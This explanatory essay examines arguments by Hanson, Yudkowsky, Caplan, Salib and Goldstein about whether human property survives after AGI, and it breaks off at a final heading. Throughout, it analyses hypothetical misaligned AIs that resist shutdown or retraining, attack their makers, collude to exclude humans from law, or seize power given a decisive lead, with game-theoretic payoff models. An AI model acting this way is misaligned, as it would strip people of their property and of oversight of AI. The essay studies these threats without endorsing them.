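# Property Rights for Humans and AIs after AGI: The Arguments of Hanson, Salib and Goldstein, Barnett and Assadi

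## What is claimed, and the 2008 debate behind it

The debate over property rights after AGI spans law, economics and AI safety. It concerns who will own what once machines do most work better than people, and whether anyone will still enforce the claims that people hold today. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people and can carry out long plans by itself. A property right is a claim to use, keep and sell something, and courts and police enforce that claim against others. Most households now live on wages. If machines take over the work, people will have to live on what they own or on what a government gives them, so the security of ownership will matter much more than it does now.

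Some of those machines may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue some goals their makers or other humans do not want. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect AGIs to be misaligned by default, because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably seek the goals that people intend. They also think this could happen soon. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. A misaligned AGI might have reason to expropriate people, which means taking their property without consent or fair payment. It could do this by force or by getting the law changed, since legal title does not protect owners if the legislature stops recognising it.

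Writers on the subject defend three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a forecast that human property rights will still be honoured after AGI. The second is a proposal that AIs should be able to own property. The third is that human property rights are safer if AIs own property too, because AIs would then lose something if the system of ownership collapsed.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a limited version of the forecast, in which humans are something like retirees living under a law they share with machines. Salib and Goldstein make the proposal for the sake of human safety, since contract and property rights would give AIs and people a reason to trade instead of fighting. Matthew Barnett expects human workers to become obsolete peacefully and to live on what they own, beside AIs with rights of their own. Guive Assadi puts the most weight on the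 connecting claim, that AIs with property would have reason to respect the property of humans. The opposing view is that power will depend on force, computing hardware, or the AIs' own values, regardless of the law.

It also matters whether an argument, if it worked, would secure people's survival, their wealth in absolute terms, with more goods than anyone has now, or their power over how the world runs. Wealth does not guarantee power, since a small shareholder can live well on a company's dividends without being able to control it.

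### The law at present

Under current law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, an AI is the property of the company that made it and has no rights or duties. The company's leaders can legally run it, retrain it or switch it off as they choose. If an AI promised a stranger work in return for computing time, the agreement would be unenforceable at best.

To own anything, an AI would need some degree of legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. An entity can have this status without a body or a conscious mind, as corporations do. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) note that nation-states, like corporations, can already make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongful harm. They would give AGIs the same private law rights but not political rights, which they think would probably do nothing to reduce the risk.

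At least two American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's House Bill 249 of 2024 forbids government bodies in the state from recognising an AI as a legal person. Both laws are obstacles to the proposal that AIs should own property, but they have no bearing on whether humans' property rights will last.

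### Could one project outrun everyone else?

Whether any such law would matter depends on whether one AI project will very quickly overtake the rest of the world by improving itself. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, called this "foom" and debated it in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. The posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

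Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its risks were almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

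Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve its own intelligence in a way humans have not. Evolution built human brains, and human brains built science and technology, but technology has not so far redesigned the brain. An AI that can rewrite the code it thinks with could use each improvement to make further ones. He illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, her total receipts grow linearly, *y = mt*. If she reinvests it, growth at each moment depends on how much she already has, *dy/dt = my*, so her money grows exponentially. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially without changes to the brain, so he reasoned that a process that also improved the brain should go faster still.

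He did not think such equations could predict the path of a real AI. His qualitative conclusion was that a system that improves itself should either run out of improvements quickly, as Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done in the 1980s, or go very far very fast. It would improve at a pace human institutions could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

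Several other things could add to the jump. An AI might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent more computers. Computer chips at the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which Yudkowsky read as a sign that the returns to better mind design do not diminish before the human level. He usually described the rise as taking weeks or hours, though near the end of the debate he wrote that a two-year rise would support his argument just as well.

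Speed by itself does not produce a single winner, since a fast improvement might spread to other projects. Yudkowsky thought it would stay with the project that made it, because the AI projects of the time had so little in common that one program could hardly use what another had learned. Even if AIs did find ways to trade improvements, he argued, people could not install them in themselves. Humans would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any of the new technologies.

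Hanson replied with an argument from economic history. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps improving its own tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone that computer tools could help build better computer tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team did not displace anyone. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

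Economic growth had jumped with farming and again with industry, and Hanson expected another jump, to an economy that doubles every week to every month. But farming and industry had left a much smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, which he attributed mainly to leaks of information. He thought it was normal for AI designs to be unable to share while the technology was young. In his view, new techniques begin in many incompatible styles and then settle on standards, and those who stay apart fall behind. He also argued that a mind needs a great deal of content as well as a good architecture, so AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage."

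Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's story required one AI to become more capable by over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He had in mind some years of human work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it could build things molecule by molecule, and further gains after that. This is easier to believe than Hanson's version, but the record of economic growth still contains nothing like it, and most of the support for it comes from reasoning about brains and feedback loops.

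### What the debate means for property

Hanson made the connection to property in a post titled "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that people can treat any new technology as a war, and that a total war exists exactly when some substantial group believes it does. He was thinking mainly of brain emulations, or "ems", which are working software copies of particular human brains. He expected ems to arrive before hand-coded AI, and he hoped that em firms would seek profits and come to depend on one another. Most conflicts in modern societies, he wrote, already happen within systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely use their gains to hurt others much.

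Yudkowsky answered that attitudes were irrelevant. He argued that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would take over the universe if doing so were worth 1,000 units to it and sharing its technology and trading were worth 10. He allowed that expectations could decide the outcome if technological progress were moderately steep, so that sharing kept everyone level and hoarding let one party pull ahead. But he thought there were points in AI development where one more discovery would give someone the option of taking over even after everyone had shared.

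The payoffs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of a "decisive lead". Hanson accepted much of the argument. He wrote that if he knew he was in a total war he would fight, and that on Yudkowsky's assumptions he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. Neither man thought a contract was worth much against a party that could defeat everybody, but they disagreed about whether there would be such a party.

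Law binds only an actor that cannot overpower everyone else, and Hanson's account of cooperation depends on this. He argued that people keep the peace on a large scale because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they would be fighting over, and because they have institutions that enforce deals. Ems would refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that keep peace among ems. An AI with no rivals would lack this reason for restraint. Years later, in an interview that Richard Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson similarly said that a lone AI might do anything in pursuit of its goal, while one among a million similar AIs would have to avoid angering the rest. In the same interview, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world below 1%.

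A world of many AIs is not automatically safe for human owners, however, and Yudkowsky feared it too. He wrote that AIs that can inspect one another's source code should find it easy to act together and could agree to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems" while still respecting property among themselves. Hanson replied by discussing how economists model minds that improve, but did not address the legal point. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, also argued that humans can keep their wealth as owners of capital only if ems are obedient and controllable, but that a human who can control ems that well can also use them to seize the world, including what other humans own.

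Hanson's promise to human owners was modest. In "Two Visions of Heritage" he wrote that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", meaning people left over from an earlier age. They probably would enforce limited rights, to land or sunlight for instance, to keep the peace among themselves. Those rights would bring even unproductive ancients a tiny fraction of all income, which would be plenty to survive on in such wealthy societies. This is a reason to expect that humans would survive, and perhaps be rich in absolute terms, but not that they would keep power. Nor did Hanson quite predict that future societies would enforce every title. If humans own most of the capital when AGI arrives, his reasoning suggests that those societies will not enforce their claim to most of the income.

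Yudkowsky asked Hanson to describe how a poor majority of AIs would come to reject the old legal system and replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about this. The question was fair because a process that lets AIs reject the large claims might also let them reject the small ones.

As of 2026, Hanson and Yudkowsky each have some evidence on their side. The leading AI systems learned from huge amounts of human writing, which is very close to the inheritance of content that Hanson said would be necessary. No single project has left the others behind, and Salib and Goldstein name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together as the companies leading the race to AGI. But AI came before ems, contrary to Hanson's guess. Yudkowsky also doubted that a machine could replace a person in one demanding job without being able to learn many others, and the leading systems are indeed general.

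A close race today does not refute Yudkowsky, because he expected one project to pull far ahead only once an AI could do AI research well enough to redesign itself. The same lead in time also produces a larger gap in capability as growth speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead of its rival is about 1.2 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the ratio is about 8,000. Hanson himself expected an economy that doubles every week to every month, so his account cannot rely on slow growth to keep the leader within reach of the law. Whether the leader stays within reach depends instead on how quickly its discoveries leak to everyone else.

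## Hanson: humans as retirees under a law shared with machines

In October 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that would stay inferior to them by being short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, some two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main issue. In "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that people should worry less about what robots want and more about whether people and robots share a law that both can accept.

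Hanson asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place that paid for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for a country whose people are sickly and dim, or choose one by how its people answer surveys about values. Natives deciding which immigrants to admit should think the same way, and prefer capable, law-abiding people they can trade with.

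Hanson argues that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them as productive partners, and the more capable the better. A robot's preferences matter little if it gets what it wants mainly through trade. Once robots are far more capable than people, humans are more like retirees choosing a country to live in. They have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the locals do, humans' "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

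This argument holds only if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. Robots will need titles and courts for their own disputes. If human titles rest on the same rules, robots cannot easily ignore those titles without weakening rules they need. But they could drop a separate law for humans with little harm to themselves. Hanson does not show that they would keep a single law, and many past legal systems enforced contracts among citizens while giving slaves almost no rights. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had described AIs that would not meet Hanson's condition, because they respect property among themselves but shut humans out.

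Hanson also made two exceptions for immigrants, and both look more serious for machines. He wrote that in a democracy a large number of newcomers might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, and that very unhappy newcomers might revolt. Anyone who can run a machine can also copy it, so machines could soon outnumber people. Salib and Goldstein would withhold political rights from AIs, which would keep them from voting to overturn the law but would not prevent a revolt.

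Property rights help only people who own property. Hanson took this up in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned of disaster if powerful AIs had the wrong values. Most horses could no longer earn their keep once cars replaced them, but people, unlike horses, can save. Wages are now far above subsistence and interest rates have long been high, so modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights are secure in the future. He granted that richer beings might still outbid those descendants for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view.

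The savings argument assumes that property rights are secure. To secure them, Hanson relied on people's ability to make commitments and monitor one another, which he thought had done more than empathy to reduce war and theft between distant peoples. He advised that humans and robots live among each other, so that alliances would include both, and that their shared institutions make as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

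### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016) Hanson worked out a detailed scenario in which ems are the first cheap AI at the human level. Copying drives the economics. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and employers will pay $5. Whoever can make copies will keep making them until the wage falls close to $1. A human who needs $10 an hour to live cannot compete, and because ems are such close substitutes for people, there are few other jobs to move to. (The dollar figures are only illustrative.)

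Humans therefore stop earning and live on their investments. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and they would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. In the book, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month.

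To explain why ems might let these idle owners keep their wealth, Hanson repeated his earlier point that attacking humans could damage institutions that ems need themselves, and he compared humans to today's retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because the two groups rely on the same legal, financial and political systems and have direct social ties. Ems might hold back too if they share such systems with humans, or use closely connected ones, and keep many ties to ordinary humans. Hanson admitted that workers today expect to retire, while no em expects to become human. But ems also retire, to slower speeds, and retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

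He called this "a reasonable hope" and offered no guarantee. The em era might last only a year or two of ordinary time, and he said he did not know what would follow it.

### After language models

In *AI Risk, Again*, posted in March 2023 after language models arrived before ems, Hanson kept most of his forecast. He still rejected foom and still expected a jump to much faster growth, most likely because of AI, though he now allowed that the AI might come in "more alien forms" than ems. He expected the jump some time in the next few centuries, which now looks slow, but his argument about property does not depend on the date.

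In the same post, Hanson estimated how well humans could control firms run by AIs. Leaders of organisations already take what economists call rents, which are gains that should go to owners and customers. AIs would be faster than their human owners and culturally more distant from them, so they might take more. He thought that rents two or even four times as high would still leave humans "a rich and growing future", as long as each firm was a small part of the economy. Some firms would suffer something like a coup, but most human wealth would be elsewhere.

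In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson described the most likely outcome as lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply many competing AIs. He also warned people not to enslave AIs that might resent it. An owner gains from a captive worker only what the worker produces beyond the cost of keeping it, and that surplus is small if easy copying holds AI wages near subsistence. Freeing AIs would then cost their owners little, while a slave revolt could cause great destruction. A coalition of AIs might still seize everything it did not already own, but its members would have to fear becoming the next targets. Assadi has since developed this last argument.

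However, Hanson has become more openly doubtful about retirement. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (April 2023), he wrote that hopes of living peacefully off investments are "far from assured" if culture changes as much in a decade as it would in a thousand years at the present rate. In the more recent *AI is Acceleration*, he expects AIs, which he sees as descendants of humans, to change their priorities and win conflicts with humans. He regards this as the normal course of history and thinks preventing it would take unprecedented powers over descendants.

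Hanson's case has also lost some support, because the social ties he described in 2016 were between humans and copies of humans, and language models have no human relatives. He does say that designers will make AIs think and act roughly like people so that they fit into human jobs, but this similarity is a weaker bond than kinship. Without the ties he described, his case rests almost wholly on shared institutions.

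Hanson does not want AIs to have every protection that humans have. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, another recent post, he hopes that capitalism will shape AI cultures. He fears that people will block this, either by forcing AIs to stay aligned with human culture or by shielding them from the market as people shield each other. Rights to own and trade would not shield AIs from the market, so he and the advocates of AI property rights need not disagree on this point.

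### People with nothing to retire on

Humans could be collectively rich while most of them are poor. Hanson's Quillette essay says that almost everyone today owns neither AIs nor the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. If AI took over the economy suddenly, these people would lose their ability to earn wages, which is most of their wealth, and without charity most humans might starve.

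Hanson's remedy is a financial contract, set out in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. The sellers first define an event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. They then split a global mix of stocks, bonds and real estate into two claims. One becomes the full asset if the event happens, and the other does if it does not. Workers buy the first and ordinary investors buy the second. Since exactly one claim will pay, their prices should add up to the price of the whole asset, and the ratio between them gives a running estimate of the risk.

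Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000-a-year job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At a fair price, that premium buys a payout of $30,000, one year's wages. A worker who will never have another job can live on that sum only if assets grow very fast afterwards, as Hanson expects. The contract in his example also pays nothing if the jobs disappear over twenty years instead of ten. The payout is also a property claim, so its value depends on courts still enforcing it once machines do most of the work.

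### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson, published a long criticism of *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016. He thought Hanson was too gloomy in calling humans marginal in the em economy. If humans own most of it, Caplan wrote, they are "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", as shareholders are in charge of a firm whose products they never touch.

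Caplan was much less hopeful about the safety of that wealth. Ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in each human year is around 40%.

That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, ems would go through 40 generations of 25 years each in a year, and the chance would be about 18%. If a generation lasts a century, which is Hanson's figure for an em's useful career, there would be ten, and the chance would be about 5%. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although a long peace might strengthen the habit of respecting human property, or ems might gradually forget the reason for it. Still, Caplan found a real weakness in the comparison with retirement, because a human in the em era would have to rely on dozens of younger generations within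 a few years, while a retiree today has to rely on only one or two.

Hanson replied that he had offered less reassurance than Caplan thought. In the exchange, which Econlib published, he wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan answered that his own calculation implied humans would probably be wiped out within about a year of the em era's start. He asked what was wrong with it, and Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic in his reply.

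Caplan did not expect this disaster himself, because he thought Hanson's comparisons between ems and humans were mostly unsound. In his view, employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humble workaholics who serve without complaint, so ems would be docile and pose no serious threat. If he is right, the behaviour of ordinary people is a poor guide to ems, and it should be a worse one to AIs that are not copies of anybody. This weakens Hanson's reassurance as well as the fear, because Hanson expects machines to leave human retirees alone on the grounds that human workers do.

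### Would shared values be better than trade?

Trade gives people only what their property can buy. Machines that wanted people to flourish would help them without payment, including those who own nothing. If engineers could reliably build such machines, people would do better with them than with machines that only obey the law. A reader of Hanson's 2009 post added that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too.

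Hanson's preference for law is easier to defend because people can check whether someone keeps a rule. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers their breaks, but can hardly tell whether it cares about them the right amount. Most people will not have built the AIs they deal with, so they would have to take the makers' word about the AIs' values. But a rule is useful only while somebody can punish the machine for breaking it. Hanson's argument therefore helps least when enforcement fails, which is when the machine's values matter most. Another reader of the post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and thought that markets would restrain them only if many robots were competing with one another.

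### Growing richer while owning less

Even if the law holds and nobody steals anything, humans could lose their position, as Europe's landowners did during the Industrial Revolution. The landowners started with most of the capital and much of the political power, and the new railways and factories needed large investments. Yet most of the new wealth went to industrialists, many of whom started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. The landowners lost their dominance over one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Today's shares and houses may likewise give their owners little claim on the future economy, because its most valuable capital does not exist yet.

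The obvious precaution is to own a little of everything through index funds, but *Also very rough response*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that it is difficult to index an economy during a radical technological change. Index funds mostly hold publicly traded companies, while new firms may do much of their growing before they go public, with their founders keeping large stakes. Even if only 1% of the original owners' remaining share passes to newcomers in each round of investment, they keep about 37% of their original share after 100 rounds.

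Hanson accepts that human wealth may fall relative to that of AIs even without violence. In his Quillette essay, he writes that AIs might gain on humans if they are more patient, more productive or better protected from theft, and that humans might then no longer be central to running civilisation. The subsistence wages he forecasts would slow this, since workers who earn only their running costs cannot save. But AIs that manage firms could collect rents, and any AI with some capital and no wish to spend it could let it grow.

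An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect of patience could be. If all wealth earns 20% a year, and humans spend 5 percentage points of that while AI owners spend nothing, human wealth grows by 15% a year and AI wealth by 20%. After 50 years, human wealth has grown by a factor of 1.15⁵⁰, or about 1,080, and AI wealth by 1.20⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Humans are far richer than before, but the ratio of their wealth to AI wealth has fallen to about 12% of its starting value.

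How much power humans lose depends on their starting share of wealth. If they begin with 99%, they still own about 92% after 50 years, and the AIs draw level after about 108. If they begin with half, they own about 11% after 50 years. The loss also depends on humans spending more as they grow richer. If they kept spending only the first year's amount, which was enough to live on then, their wealth would grow about 6,800-fold over the 50 years, and the ratio of their wealth to the AIs' would fall only to 75% of its starting value. But if AI managers took the 5 points as rents, spending less would not help, and the managers could invest what they took.

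In this example, secure property rights keep humans comfortable, but they don't ensure that humans can afford every good. If the price of land rose as fast as AI wealth, a human's savings would buy about 12% as much land as at the start. People who already owned their homes could stay in them, but their children might be unable to buy. The same problem would arise in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), where Assadi also imagines humans as "pure rentiers", meaning people who live entirely on what they own.

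Secure property rights do not protect humans' power in the same way, and humans could begin to lose that power while they still own nearly everything. A reader of Caplan's criticism suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning. Hanson replied on Econlib that controlling is not always so easy, and told the reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today.

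## Salib and Goldstein: contract and property rights as a way to avoid conflict

Hanson thought machines might respect human property even if humans had no skills left to sell. Salib and Goldstein are less hopeful about people who have nothing to offer. They expect misaligned AGIs and their owners to have good reasons to attack each other, and they argue that giving AIs contract and property rights would make both sides better off keeping the peace. The plan works only as long as AIs gain from trading with people.

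### Why both sides would attack

An AI whose goals overlap with its company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will therefore want to switch off or retrain the first AI. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it has reason to resist. The police and courts would side with the company, so the AI would be in conflict with everyone who might help the company. Neither side gains from a limited attack, because the other could recover and retaliate.

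Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack the other or ignore it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A game with these incentives is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone.

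The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at this stage. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a lot and that striking is better than defending. They accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

The model also applies only to AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, roughly human level with a wide margin on either side. People can reliably control low-power AIs, so these pose little threat. High-power AIs could reliably defeat humanity and may need nothing from it.

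### Why a right not to be deleted would fail

A right not to be deleted or permanently switched off, the obvious protection for an AI, would only make its exploitation milder, because its owner could still make it work on human goals all the time. With this right, humans in the model who exploit an obedient AI get 3,500 instead of 5,000, and the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

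This peace is fragile. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans keep less than 2,999 after giving the AI the more than 1,000 it still needs to obey, so they would do better to leave it alone. But an AI that humans leave alone does better by attacking. A transfer can prevent this only if a lone attacker gets more than 4,000. Even with the original numbers, humans are safe only while they exploit the AI, so they would be less safe if they became kinder to it.

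AIs would also have little reason to trust the promise. Anything the right gives them is something humans could otherwise have taken, so humans would always be tempted to revoke it. The temptation is greater if AIs are getting stronger, because humans might want to attack while they can still win.

### How contracts could help

Salib and Goldstein have in mind contracts for ordinary business, rather than contracts not to attack, which would be useless because no court would be left to enforce them against the winner. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. Without enforcement, a small sale is also a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a party who takes the goods and does not pay gets 5, while an honest trade gives each side 3. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

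A single trade earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from an attack, but trade can continue for many rounds, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Humans would also have a selfish reason to keep respecting AIs' contract and property rights, which they would not have for an AI's right not to be deleted.

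Contracts need other rights to support them. Without property rights, an owner or a government could take an AI's earnings. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese partners, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. AIs would also need the right to sue for wrongful harm, because otherwise people could make them offers that were really threats.

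AI companies would lose a lot under this plan, because an AI cannot bargain freely if its maker directs all its time or can switch it off for making a deal. Salib accepted this in an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. Companies might then stop building such AIs or move abroad. He suggested that an AI could owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a capped return. He agreed that this would discourage some trade and so make peace slightly less valuable.

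Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, a right to copy themselves or a broad right to privacy. Rapid improvement or copying could suddenly make war more attractive to AIs. Privacy would let AIs develop new abilities in secret, and wars are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. Barnett would give AIs more rights.

### How much trade is enough?

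Salib and Goldstein treat a payoff in the distant future as worth as much as one today. They write in a footnote that dropping this assumption would generally only mean that trade needs more rounds. The calculations below are not theirs but use the same payoffs.

Let *d* be the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of its value now. It is below 1 if the players are impatient or if trade might stop. Endless trade is then worth

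3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, the footnote is correct, and trade overtakes the attack after about 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. At 0.999, however, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds would be enough.

This condition is stricter the longer a round lasts. If a round is a day, peace survives as long as the players discount a year's delay by less than about 20%, but if it is a year, the limit is 0.06%. Peace depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with what an attack could seize, and nobody knows this for AGI. Salib told Filan that the model's two players and its lack of a discount rate "are all going to be false in the real world".

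Trade must also have no foreseeable end. Once fewer than 1,667 rounds remain, an attack is worth more than the rest of the trade. Each side can foresee this and has reason to strike first, which gives the other reason to strike even earlier. Salib accepted in the interview that a predictable end to trade in the near future would bring the conflict forward to the present.

The players in the article's appendix cooperate in a game of only three rounds, which seems to avoid this problem, but they cooperate only because an attacker's payoff replaces everything it earned before. Each round of honest trade yields 4, for a total of 12, and a lone attacker gets 10. If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, an AI that traded twice and then attacked would have 8 + 10 = 18, and peace would collapse. It is hard to see why an AI would lose the benefit of computing time it had already used.

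### Law as a way to coordinate

Even if trade is valuable enough, peace is not certain. The new game is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. An AI that expects an attack can expect to get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

With the same payoffs, if trade is worth 5,001, a player should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other side will too. If trade is worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. A common test of which choice is less risky assumes that the other side is equally likely to attack or trade. Attacking then pays 3,000 on average and trading pays half its full value, so trading is less risky only if it is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds. Salib and Goldstein say in the appendix that cooperation is the less risky choice by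 this test, but with the numbers they use there, both choices pay 6 on average.

Salib and Goldstein argue that domestic law can affect how humans treat AIs, although some theorists of international relations think that law has little effect between powers that no government can control. AI companies, judges and police do follow domestic law, they say, and few of them would honour an AI's contracts unless the law required it. They argue that granting rights would also give AIs more confidence in humans, even if the law could not change anyone's payoffs, because it would show that humans understand the gains from trade and mean to cooperate.

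Salib and Goldstein also offer evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people studied could not copy themselves or expect to become far stronger than their trading partners within a few years, as AIs might.

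### Will people have anything to sell?

At first, humans could sell their computers and other resources to AIs. Salib and Goldstein admit that these sales would last only until AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human labour.

People may stay better than AIs at some jobs for a while. The article's example is handling objects in the real world, such as folding laundry, though its authors do not expect this advantage to last very long. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model can fold clothes. Its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0% for an earlier model on both tasks. Sweeping around server racks was one of the jobs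 Salib had suggested to Filan for humans.

In a trial, a humanoid robot running Google's models also sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. The news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. A 4% failure rate is still high for a factory, but physical skill no longer looks like a safe long-term source of human income.

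Salib and Goldstein put more weight on comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task while giving up less valuable output elsewhere than someone else would. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better. This trade would not end if the AI became more capable, and it could become more valuable.

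Whether an AI gains by hiring humans depends on what AIs are short of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair takes an AI one hour on a chip and one kilowatt-hour of electricity, while a human worker needs no chip but uses ten kilowatt-hours in food, heating and transport. The AI gains by hiring the human if chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, but loses if energy is scarce, because it would use ten kilowatt-hours to save one. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy in this way would want to take over the world's energy supply and let humans starve.

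They suggest that a powerful AI could end an energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips again. But it could also learn to make chips cheaply, and more chips would need more power. The argument gives no reason to expect the lasting shortage to be of chips, which is the one that suits humans.

Even a shortage of chips does not guarantee a living wage. Salib agreed with Filan that competition among workers could push wages below what people need to survive. Explaining a task to a human might also take more of an AI's resources than doing it. Salib thought it was very important that the end of human usefulness not be obvious, since both sides must believe that trade could go on indefinitely. Better forecasts could therefore make war more likely if they showed that human labour would soon be worthless.

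### What peace would leave to humans

Salib and Goldstein also argue that war wastes resources, which gives both sides a reason to compromise. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting and should accept any settlement that gives it more.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for humans if AIs are stronger. If a war would destroy only 5% and AIs had a 95% chance of winning, humans could expect to end up with 4.75% and AIs with 90.25%. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but it would leave humans with between 4.75% and 9.75%. That might be enough to make every human rich if the economy had grown enormously, but it would give humans little power.

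Salib's own comparison in the interview with Filan has the same implication. He said the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but prefers to buy its coffee. Guatemala survives and gains from the trade, but has little say in what the United States does.

### Would rights make AIs too strong?

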